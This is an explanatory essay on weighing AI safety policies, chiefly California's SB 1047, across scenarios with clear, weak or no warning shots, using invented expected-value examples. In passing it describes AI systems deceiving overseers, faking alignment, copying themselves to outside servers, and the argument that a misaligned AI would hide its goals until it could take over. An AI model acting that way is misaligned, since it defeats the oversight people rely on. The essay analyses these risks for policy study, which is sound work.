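# Judging AI policies by the future scenarios in which they help most

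## The question raised by California's SB 1047

Many proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened yet, and the value of such a law depends partly on what happens before then. If a smaller AI disaster alarms everyone first, legislators may pass strong rules whether or not an earlier law exists. Without that alarm, the earlier law may be the only one in place. One way to judge an AI policy is therefore to sort possible futures into a few scenarios by how much warning people get before an AI catastrophe, and to ask what the policy adds in each. Such a warning is usually called a warning shot, meaning an event caused by AI that reveals a larger danger but falls short of irreversible catastrophe. A warning shot may be clear to nearly everyone, it may be weak because it is small, hidden or disputed, or it may never come.

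The issue came up in 2024 in an argument about SB 1047, a California bill. Emmett Shear, a technology executive who had briefly run OpenAI the year before, wrote on Twitter that the bill had improved a lot and no longer looked actively bad. He then asked its supporters for "the specific chain of causal events" by which the law would make the world safer. *What is SB 1047 for?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, took up the question because nobody seemed to have written down a concise answer. Two commenters gave opposite accounts of when the bill would help most.

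### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to very large models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million doing so. A state agency could revise the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

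SB 1047 covered only extreme harms, which it called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a loosely supervised model that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

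Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include how the developer would test for critical harms and under what conditions it would order a full shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request. The bill also prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly independent audit from 2026, made developers report safety incidents to the attorney general, and protected employees who disclosed violations.

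The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Guide to SB 1047* that the main thing the bill would add to existing law was transparency. Outsiders would know when a company was training such a model, could read its plan and its test results, and could complain if either looked bad.

### The amendments and the veto

The bill had more oversight mechanisms at the start of the year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 20 version, which created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, and certify its finding to the division under penalty of perjury. The division would review developers' annual certifications, issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers, publish anonymized incident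 reports and advise the attorney general on violations. The attorney general could recover up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

A committee of the California Assembly kept the division that summer but proposed to place it under a new Board of Frontier Models. On August 15, Wiener removed the division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The existing Government Operations Agency took over three of the division's tasks: adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The board stayed and grew from five members to nine. Civil penalties now applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm became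 a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and the amendments removed the perjury clause. The bill became stricter in one way, requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports now that there was no division to receive them.

The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin describes the bar as high, since California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

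The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate passed it the next day, by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic gave it measured support after winning some amendments, and said that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would hurt open-source and academic work. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Scott Kohler (2024) found that the two camps disagreed about whether frontier models might pose catastrophic risks at all, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether regulating misuse would be a better approach. Shear's question is separate from these, because someone could agree with the bill's supporters on all three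 and still not know what concrete changes it would make.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security". But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. Newsom convened a group of AI experts, whose recommendations informed a second bill from Wiener.

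That bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). Companies have 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, puts similar duties on large frontier developers and adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster calls a first for a state law (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). SB 1047 would have started such audits two years earlier.

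### Two answers to the question

The LessWrong post's own answer concedes that, in the short run, the bill would mostly make binding what the leading companies had already promised voluntarily. Its larger value would be as a "tripwire". At some point a test would show that a new model could, for example, help someone build a bioweapon or deceive the people overseeing it. Officials would then ask how the company knew the model was safe. The company would produce a plan, which would probably be poor, and the Board of Frontier Models would tell the attorney general so. The hope was that development would stop until companies had better plans, and that outside researchers would meanwhile invent tests good enough to show that a model with dangerous abilities was safe anyway. The post treats inventing those tests as an unsolved scientific problem.

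According to the post, the original bill let the attorney general refuse permission to build the model, whereas the amended one would need "additional political work" at that step. This somewhat overstates the attorney general's power under the March version, which required going to court and allowed full shutdown orders only in cases of harm or imminent risk. Still, a test result sets off this chain of events, and no disaster occurs in it.

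One commenter expected the bill to matter by a different route, through liability after a disaster. Laid out in steps, the liability argument runs:

1. A concrete catastrophe that does not end civilization may come before any that does. A terrorist might use AI to build a biological weapon or to attack critical infrastructure.
2. After such an event, the state will need a way to hold companies liable and to enforce stricter standards.
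3. SB 1047 would already be in place as a tool for both.
4. Where no warning shot comes before an existential threat, good regulation was always going to be extremely difficult to get.
5. So the bill makes its main difference after a survivable catastrophe, and no large difference where there is no warning.

The reply agreed that warning shots make governance easier and drew the opposite conclusion. It held that SB 1047 "somewhat differentially helps more" where warnings are absent or weak. Its reasoning, which can be called the surface-area argument, needs two steps that the commenter left implicit (the second and the fourth):

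1. After a serious warning shot, regulation would be much easier to pass even if SB 1047 did not exist.
2. Much of what the bill does in that scenario would therefore happen anyway, and the bill adds less there.
3. SB 1047 creates more "surface area" for agencies to exist and to notice problems before they happen.
4. Where the warning is weak or missing, little else would do that job.
5. So the bill helps more in those scenarios than after a clear warning.

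Surface area here means the staff, information channels, legal definitions and powers that a government can use to notice a problem and act on it.

### Where the arguments part

The disputed premise is that a serious warning shot would bring regulation even without SB 1047. Under the liability argument, the bill's benefit includes everything officials could do with it after a disaster, while the surface-area argument excludes whatever they could have done without it. Excluding this is the right way to compare scenarios, because a policy's marginal benefit in a scenario is how much better things go with the policy than without it, given what people would have done anyway. For example, if a catastrophe strikes and the legislature passes a stricter law six months later, SB 1047 contributes six months of earlier authority, plus whatever a law passed after the event cannot supply.

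That remainder may be worth something. A negligent developer would already face ruinous lawsuits under existing law, as Mowshowitz points out, but SB 1047 would have given the attorney general clear standing to sue after a disaster and given the court a written safety plan against which to measure the company's conduct. Another commenter under the post imagined a case where the plan would matter, in which a company told the government it had a shutdown procedure when it had none, and hundreds of people died as a result. A legislature can strengthen penalties after a disaster, but it has to require the written plan beforehand.

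Mowshowitz warns that a crisis "does not typically make good law", and that opponents of SB 1047 would like the post-crisis version far less. If that is correct, it helps both sides a little. Regulation would come after a crisis, as the surface-area argument requires, but it might be worse than rules legislators had written calmly, and an existing statute might give them something better to build on. The reply's claim that regulation would be "much easier" to pass leaves open whether the regulation would be any good.

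The liability argument has a weakness in its fourth step. If good regulation is extremely hard to get without a warning shot, a scenario without one is likely to go badly, but it does not follow that the bill would add little there. If anything, the bill would add more, since a law already on the books matters more when nobody can pass another one. To reach the conclusion, the commenter must also claim that a law as modest as SB 1047 would be too weak, on its own, to change the outcome.

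That further claim is plausible, and it gives some reason to doubt the surface-area argument too. The most detailed comment under the post defends the bill as emergency preparedness. The commenter thought much of the danger comes from governments reacting too late, and that published protocols would inform officials and make it "someone's job" to read them. But the commenter also expected companies to write long, pleasant documents that committed them to very little, and thought their voluntary policies already did this. Someone in government would need the skill to recognize such documents, and employees would need a way to report misleading ones. Another commenter doubted that the officials would stay honest over the long run and wanted the law to have an expiry date.

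By then the amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have had exactly that job. Under the final bill, the surviving board had to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations before they could take effect, so a participant in the thread was not quite correct to call it purely advisory. Still, a nine-member board that approves regulations provides less oversight than a division that reviews every developer's certification. The limit on penalties also weakened prevention, since fines would now require harm or imminent risk. Publishing the protocols partly compensated for these changes, because journalists and outside researchers could read them. On balance, the August changes reduced what the bill could do before a disaster more than what it could do afterwards, which moved SB 1047 closer to the law that the liability argument describes.

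## Calculating a policy's benefit in each scenario

Some simple arithmetic shows where the two SB 1047 commenters disagreed. Let s stand for a scenario (a clear warning shot, a weak one or none), P(s) for its probability, and b(s) for a policy's marginal benefit in it. The policy's value V is

V = Σ P(s) × b(s)

where Σ means multiplying the two numbers in each scenario and adding up the results. A policy helps a scenario differentially when b(s) is larger there than elsewhere. The commenters argued only about that. Neither gave the scenarios probabilities, so settling their argument would still not show what the bill was worth.

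Any unit works for the benefit b(s) if it is the same in every scenario. Percentage points of catastrophe risk are convenient. For example, a policy that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 16% has a benefit of 4.

Other writers on AI risk use similar formulas. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a forum post about how hard it will be to make AI systems behave as people want, multiplies the probability of a possible world by the value of an intervention there and by its tractability. The product of the last two factors corresponds to b(s). In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill weigh each scenario's probability against the impact one could expect to have in it, which they call leverage. Their scenarios differ in when AI research becomes fully automated (by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045).

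Taylor and MacAskill also note that removing a point of risk may be worth more in one scenario than in another, because the future it saves may be better. Their rough estimates make a future without an AI takeover 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Removing one point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as removing about 1.3 (Taylor) or 1.5 (MacAskill) points in the 2027 scenario. They say that making the estimates on a different day could easily have changed the order. Counting a point equally in all three warning scenarios is also a simplification, but nobody has good numbers for correcting it.

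### What would have happened anyway

Economists who assess regulations call what would happen without a rule its baseline. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University warns that a baseline is not the same as present conditions, since some changes will come with or without the rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared two versions of the US government's guidance and found that both tell agencies to forecast the world without the regulation. The newer version adds that the baseline should include any likely growth in the harm. North Carolina's Office of State Budget and Management's rule of thumb is to include only what one would reasonably expect even if the state never adopted the rule. A law that a legislature would pass after an AI disaster meets that test, so it belongs in the baseline for SB 1047.

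Three quantities are enough to put this into the formula. Let r be the chance that an equivalent law passes later anyway, d the benefit of having the law rather than none, and h the benefit of having it early when an equivalent would have followed. With probability 1 − r no later law would have come, and the policy earns d. With probability r a later law would have come, and the policy earns only its head start, h. So in each scenario

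b(s) = (1 − r)·d + r·h

which is the same as d − r·(d − h). Written that way, the formula shows that a high r hurts a policy only to the extent that h falls short of d. If having the law early were worth as much as having it at all, it would not matter whether legislators were going to act later.

According to the surface-area argument, SB 1047 helps more where warnings are weak or absent, mainly because r is lower there. Suppose d is 5 points in every scenario and a head start is worth nothing. If r is 0.8 after a clear warning, then b = 0.2 × 5 = 1. If r is 0.2 after a weak warning, then b = 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the bill helps four times as much after the weak warning.

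Someone who argues from liability that the bill matters most after a survivable disaster can accept both values of r but dispute h. Perhaps the written safety plan and the clear standing to sue are worth a lot in the months after a disaster. Setting h at 4 after a clear warning gives b = 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, slightly more than the 4 points after a weak warning. The bill then helps more after a clear warning, even though legislators are no more or less likely to act than before.

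But this reversal depends on leaving h at zero after a weak warning. If a head start is worth 4 points there too, the bill's benefit after a weak warning rises to 4.8 and is again larger than after a clear one, as the surface-area argument implies. With these values of r and the same d and h in both scenarios, this is true for any h below 5. The liability argument therefore holds only if being early is worth more after a clear disaster than after a murky one. This is plausible, because prosecutors can use a safety plan most effectively when everyone agrees that an AI system caused the harm. But even if h is zero after a weak warning, it has to be at least 3.75 after a clear one, which is three quarters of the law's whole value. That seems high for a head start of perhaps six months, unless most of the law's value lies in documents that companies must write beforehand.

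If no warning comes, r is probably small and b is close to d, so claiming that SB 1047 would do little in that scenario means claiming that d is small.

Some general evidence on r comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 state policies that US voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). Policies that barely passed should be like those that barely failed in most other ways, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

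The losers' share is a rough estimate of r over a very long period. Over the few years that may matter for AI, r would be lower, because many of the rejected policies took years or decades to pass. An estimate of d should also allow for repeal, because about a fifth of the winning policies were no longer in force.

Gill, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local land conservation referendums. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than those where one barely passed. Advocates often tried again, but most defeats were not made up for by a later win. Both studies cover ordinary politics, mostly without a disaster, so they are better evidence about r after a weak warning or none than about r after a clear one. The record of laws passed after disasters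 is better evidence about r after a clear warning.

The formula also treats the later law as independent of the early one. A reader of *On the proposed California SB 1047* doubted this, and wrote that their view of the bill depended mostly on its effect on later laws. h goes up if an early law gives legislators a foundation to build on, but it can be negative if the law lets them feel they have already dealt with the problem.

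### An invented example

The following table compares three policies. All the numbers are invented, and the benefits are in percentage points of catastrophe risk removed.

| | Clear warning | Weak warning | No warning | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Policy A: reporting law with a staffed agency | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Policy B: emergency bill, drafted and held ready | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
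| Policy C: reporting law with standing emergency powers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

Policy A, which creates an agency, helps little after a clear warning because the legislature would probably create one then anyway. It helps most after a weak warning, when someone has to interpret the incident reports. With no warning, the agency's staff may still notice a problem in a company's test results, but they have less evidence.

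Policy B becomes law only after a disaster lets its supporters pass it. Its benefit comes from getting the later law passed sooner or making it better, so one has to estimate b(s) directly instead of splitting it into r, d and h. Policy C lets officials act after a clear warning without waiting for a new law, though its powers are narrower than those in the emergency bill. Reports also give those officials some grounds to act after a weak warning. In the no-warning scenario, nothing triggers the powers, and Policy C provides no agency staff to look for problems.

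Policy A's expected benefit is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.5. Its lead over Policy C is 0.1 points, much less than the uncertainty in any of the scores. When people cannot agree on the probabilities, they can use the same scores to compare the policies by regret (how far each policy falls short of the best one in each scenario) or check how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the ranking.

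Judging policies only in the likeliest scenario, a common shortcut, can exaggerate the differences between them and even pick the worst one. In the table, the likeliest scenario is a weak warning, where Policy A scores 4 and Policy B scores 1. B therefore looks a quarter as good as A, although its expected benefit is four fifths as large. If the probabilities were instead 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, a weak warning would still be the likeliest scenario and A would still be the best policy in it. But A would have the lowest expected benefit, at 2.35 compared with 2.45 for B and 2.55 for C. *Broad timelines* prompted a similar discussion about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. One participant took its thesis to be that people should spread their probabilities widely and let that shape their decisions.

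### When a policy changes the scenario

The policies so far have not changed the probabilities of the scenarios, but some policies would. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a forum post whose author wants a ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, lists this as a benefit of modest laws. If companies must publish their safety tests and employees can safely report wrongdoing, the public is more likely to hear about alarming behavior by AI systems. An incident that would have stayed secret then becomes a warning shot, though perhaps a weak one.

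To include this effect one needs the risk in each scenario as well as the policy's benefit. Let R(s) be the risk without the policy and R′(s) the risk with it, and let P(s) and P′(s) be the scenario's probability without and with the policy. Then

V = Σ P(s) × R(s) − Σ P′(s) × R′(s)

If the policy does not affect the probabilities, this reduces to the earlier formula, because R(s) − R′(s) is simply b(s).

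Suppose the risk without any policy is 10 points after a clear warning, 20 after a weak one and 30 with none. The average risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 19 points. Policy A lowers the three risks to 9, 16 and 29. With the original probabilities, the average falls to 16.5 points, so the benefit is 2.5 points, as before.

Suppose that Policy A also exposes hidden incidents, and so moves 0.1 of probability from "none" to "weak". The average risk is then 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 16 + 0.1 × 29 = 15.2 points, and the benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.8. The extra 1.3 points arise because the risk is 16 instead of 29 in a tenth of all futures. Policy C has reporting rules but no staff to follow up the reports. Policy A's narrow lead over it becomes wide, at least if C therefore exposes no hidden incidents.

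This result assumes that half of the futures in the "none" scenario, which had a probability of 0.2, contain an incident for someone to expose. According to the forum post, incident reporting may help less than this, because there may be no incidents, or they may go undetected or come too late. The calculation also assumes that the warning itself causes the lower risk. Futures without a warning may be riskier partly because AI advances faster in them, and exposing an incident would not slow it down. If exposure lowered the risk in those futures only to 22 points, the extra benefit would be 0.7 and the total 3.2, which is still clearly better than 2.5.

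The same arithmetic can make preventing a disaster look harmful. Suppose that Policy A also stops some of the accidents that would have served as clear warnings, and that this moves 0.1 of probability from "clear" to "none" with no other change. Its benefit would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. This is partly because the scores count only the final catastrophe and leave out the people the accident would have killed. Adding those deaths to the sum would help. The deaths are also fairly certain once the accident happens, while the legislature's wise response to them is a guess. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore refuses to hope for a disaster, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent. She also denies that a warning shot would bring good regulation by itself. If she is right, the risk after a clear warning is higher than 10 points, and the supposed harm of preventing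 one is smaller.

### Futures that could go either way

Another approach is to concentrate on the scenarios in which people's actions matter most. In a May 2023 talk, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI sorted futures into "bumper" scenarios, in which everything turns out well whatever people do, "waterfall" scenarios, in which catastrophe comes whatever they do, and "tightrope" scenarios, in which careful action can prevent it. His slides recommend giving tightrope scenarios special attention, "all else equal". Alexander Saeri's written summary of the talk, which has the same title, goes further and advises acting as if in a tightrope scenario "regardless of its probability".

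That is correct if every policy has zero benefit in the bumper and waterfall scenarios, because V is then just the tightrope scenario's probability times the policy's benefit there. Halving the probability halves the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged, though the probability would still matter to someone choosing between AI policy and, for example, malaria nets. But benefits outside the tightrope scenario are rarely zero, and small benefits add up if the scenarios are likely enough. A policy that removes 10 points of risk in a scenario with a 5% probability is worth 0.5 points, which is less than the 0.95 points from a policy that removes a single point in the other 95% of futures.

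*Success without dignity*, a forum post on avoiding an AI takeover, uses a smoother version of the idea, the "logistic success curve". This S-shaped curve relates the chance of success, p, to how favorable conditions are, and its slope is proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at a 1% chance of success, so the same small improvement in conditions raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. The post places the present in the steep part of the curve, where "marginal effort is most valuable".

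Applying this to warning shots requires an estimate of the risk in each scenario. With the invented risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the chance of avoiding it gives 0.09 after a clear warning, 0.16 after a weak one and 0.21 with none, so effort would do the most good where no warning comes. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 98% likely without a warning would get about 0.02 for that scenario and rank it last. The two SB 1047 commenters seem to differ in roughly this way: one considered the no-warning scenario nearly hopeless, and the other considered the clear-warning scenario closer to safe.

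A supporter of preparing for warning shots can reply that the outcome is also uncertain in futures with a clear warning, because the response to the warning may go well or badly. Suppose that a good response leaves a risk of 2 points and a bad one a risk of 34, and that the chance of a good response is 75%. The average risk is then only 10 points, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a good response lowers it by 3.2 points. By this measure, improving the response can help a lot even in a scenario that appears safe.

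The reply seems right but incomplete, and it explains what policies like B are for. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that future warnings will be "a lot more helpful" if people start preparing now. But it says warnings are unlikely to be clear, which would lower P(s) for the scenario in which Policy B does best. The example also sets a high standard for B, which would have to raise the chance of a good response from 75% to about 91% to earn its 5 points after a clear warning. A draft bill might do that if the main danger were delay, but it would do much less if the main danger were that legislators blamed the wrong cause or that a powerful industry blocked the bill.

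### Costs and the use of effort

A policy's expected benefit has to be weighed against its costs, some of which arise in every scenario. An agency pays its staff whether or not an incident ever occurs, while an emergency bill costs little until someone passes it. If legislators would pay up to $1 billion to remove one point of catastrophe risk, an agency that costs $600 million over its lifetime costs the equivalent of 0.6 points. Assuming Policy A doesn't change the scenario probabilities, its net value would be 1.9 points. If drafting Policy B and keeping it up to date costs the equivalent of 0.05 points, B's net value is slightly higher, at 1.95 points.

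A policy can have downsides beyond the money spent on it. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* lists the loss of useful technology when rules slow AI development, and the possibility that a law gets in the way of more sensible rules that companies would have written themselves. The author thinks the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies the first and finds the second hard to believe, given the companies' record.

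The author worries more about opportunity cost, since advocates could spend the same time on stronger laws. Opportunity cost depends on the value of campaigning for a policy, which is much smaller than the value of the policy itself. A campaign that raises Policy A's chance of passing by 10 percentage points is worth a tenth of 2.5, or 0.25 points. A campaign for a much stricter law that would remove 10 points of risk is worth 0.2 points if it raises that law's chance of passing by only 2 percentage points. These figures are invented, and a small change in either campaign's prospects would reverse the order.

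The opportunity cost of supporting a policy also depends on how much work the support takes. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* points out that publicly endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act took nothing away from a stronger bill, because no stronger bill was competing with them. A group that mostly campaigns for strict rules can sign a letter for a modest law in an afternoon. If support would mean spending two years getting that law through a legislature, the paper favors working on something stronger instead.

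## Clear warnings, weak warnings and none

Nobody can estimate what a policy would add after a clear warning shot without first deciding which events would count as one. Five questions sort the cases:

1. Do the public and legislators know about the event?
2. How much harm did it do?
3. How soon did investigators trace it to AI?
4. Do experts agree on what it means?
5. Does it point to a danger larger than itself?

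An event is a warning shot only if the answer to the last question is yes. It is a clear one if it also did serious harm in public, investigators found AI's part in it while people were still paying attention, and most experts and decision-makers draw much the same lesson from it. A warning shot that fails any of these conditions is weak. Public attention could last weeks after one event and a year after another.

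Most AI failures are ordinary incidents. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit record of harms and near misses, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). A chatbot that invents a refund policy does some harm but gives no evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A near miss, such as a company catching a model as it copies itself to an outside server, is a weak warning at best because nobody gets hurt. A disaster, meaning an event that does very large harm, need not be a warning shot. If trading software wiped out a bank, the loss could run to billions without showing anyone that people might lose control of AI.

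### The charge of circularity

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A promise to worry once one occurs is therefore circular, because an event counts as a warning shot only if it convinces people. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Some observers took this as a sign of worse to come. Others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and many found it funny because the chatbot could not carry out its threats. Gwern expects early warnings generally to look like this, because a system too weak to do real damage will usually look clumsy when it tries.

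The five questions partly answer the objection. Anyone can check how public an event was, how much harm it did and how long the investigation took without asking who felt persuaded. Judging whether the event points to a larger danger requires a theory of that danger, but people can write down in advance which events would count under their theory. They may still disagree about whether a particular event qualifies. Holly Elmore recalls in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that AI safety researchers used to regard deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, as a reason to stop everything. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, experts argued over whether it was what they had meant.

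Agreement among experts is the most circular of the five, since it measures who was convinced. But it is still different from action, because legislators can agree that an event was alarming and pass no law. The definition of a clear warning has to exclude whether legislators act. Otherwise, the claim that clear warnings lead to regulation would be true by definition, and we could no longer use evidence to estimate r, the chance of a later law in the earlier formula.

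*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which argues for halting frontier AI development, makes the opposite choice. It calls a warning successful only if effective action follows, and one of its eight criteria is whether the event turns people against AI development. These choices suit a campaign for a halt but would not help someone estimate r. Some of its other criteria are useful additions. An event makes more of an impression if it is sudden and unexpected, and it has to come early enough for people to act on it.

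### Whether a warning will come

The older argument for expecting no warning, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an AI system with its own goals would have good reason to behave well while its developers could still shut it down or retrain it. A system capable of taking over would see this and give no sign until it could win, and weaker systems would not try to take over. If this is right, all useful work has to happen in advance, and preparing for a warning is pointless.

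AI development has not gone quite as the argument assumed. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system with unwanted goals may have to choose between attempting a takeover that will probably fail and losing those goals in the next round of training. Models' abilities are also uneven, and one that writes excellent code may badly misjudge the practical obstacles to a takeover and try too early. If progress is slow or stalls, systems will also spend longer able to do damage but unable to take over. Some people in the field saw the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as the kind of warning these conditions make more likely.

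The reply is not conclusive, since a system that expected to shape its successor's goals could still have reason to wait. It is also a stronger reason to expect a weak warning than a clear one, because the systems that act too early will tend to be those that overestimate their abilities, and their failures may look as harmless as Sydney's threats. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that any disaster people survive will probably come from a fairly dumb AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to build a bioweapon, companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

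Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives two further reasons why a useful shock may not come. One is that safeguards may prevent small harms but not large ones. If models refuse to help amateurs, the people who get past the safeguards will be well-resourced and determined, and the first visible attack could be enormous. So far this argument fits biological weapons better than hacking. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a 2025 operation in which an AI agent did most of the hacking, and a breach in 2025 and 2026 of nine Mexican government agencies by attackers using AI coding agents. Models that anyone can download are also very hard to safeguard.

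Leicht's other reason is that near misses rarely make national headlines. A laboratory test might catch a dangerous model before its release, or a supplier might grow suspicious of an AI agent's order for pathogens just in time. Such cases look good in a slide presentation, Leicht writes, but do little to change politics. This matters most if AI gets more dangerous by making one huge event more and more likely, rather than by causing steadily larger harms, because people would then see a series of near misses before the catastrophe.

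Some evidence suggests that officials will act without a disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But an export-control order against two models is much less than a lasting law.

### Whether people would recognize it

Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She mainly argues that a disaster serves as a warning only to people who are already prepared to understand it. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimize cost and suffering. One hospital reports a power outage and another reports a bad software update. A grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause,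 much of the public has moved on, and some commentators are debating whether the patients should have been kept alive.

Elmore says an event works as a warning only if it supplies evidence that a person would already have accepted as proof of danger, the person recognizes it quickly, and it suggests what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She knew enough linguistics to have firm views about what computers could not do, and within months of seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, she had left her job and started PauseAI US.

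Her hospital case is persuasive partly because it is confusing. The deaths are scattered, and nobody connects them to AI for a long time, so the case is a weak warning by the tests above. A single event with an obvious cause would need less preparation, though people could still disagree about the remedy.

One commenter replied that politics often changes little for long periods, then legislators become unusually attentive for a short time. On this view, advocates should keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid using up their credibility too early, and build relationships before they push for anything. Elmore agreed, but answered that nobody can exploit a sudden opening unless other people have already done the slow work of persuasion. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to divide the effort.

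Another commenter thought that accidents matter less for politics than for engineering. Air-crash investigators learn things from wreckage that they could not have learned from theory, and AI researchers could learn from failures in the same way. The If Anyone Builds It website gives a reason to doubt this. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. How much an accident helps engineers therefore depends on how well researchers can explain their models.

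Legislators are most willing to act when a harm occurs, and Leicht also worries that AI's role may emerge long afterwards. By then, legislators may have fixed something else, such as hospital software or firewalls. Leicht wants policy organizations to invest in finding AI's part in a harm much faster. This would move probability from the weak-warning scenario to the clear-warning one.

Even a shock that everyone blames on AI may draw attention to the wrong issue. Developers try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first shock may come from a smaller one, such as a faked video of a senior official that sets off a market panic. Legislators would respond by regulating deepfakes. Leicht suspects that later shocks would then have less effect on policy, because parties would have taken sides and laws would already be in place. The comparison is with France's Maginot Line, an expensive response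 to German rearmament that German forces bypassed in 1940.

This last claim is a guess, and a first law on the wrong subject might also create an agency that is useful later. But if Leicht is right, advocates should ally with unions and critics of present-day AI harms, since nobody knows whose issue will come up first.

### Whether governments would act

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated COVID-19 as a trial run for AI. In early 2021 Soares had urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, to practice by getting governments to deal sensibly with biological risks. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few scientists wanted to do it, much of the money was public, and a pandemic had just killed millions. By October 2022, Soares wrote, campaigners had been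 able to do "approximately nothing".

Soares thinks AI would be harder because huge commercial interests favor pressing ahead and the case for danger is more abstract. So anyone counting on governments to respond well to an AI warning has to explain why sensible advisers would be more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

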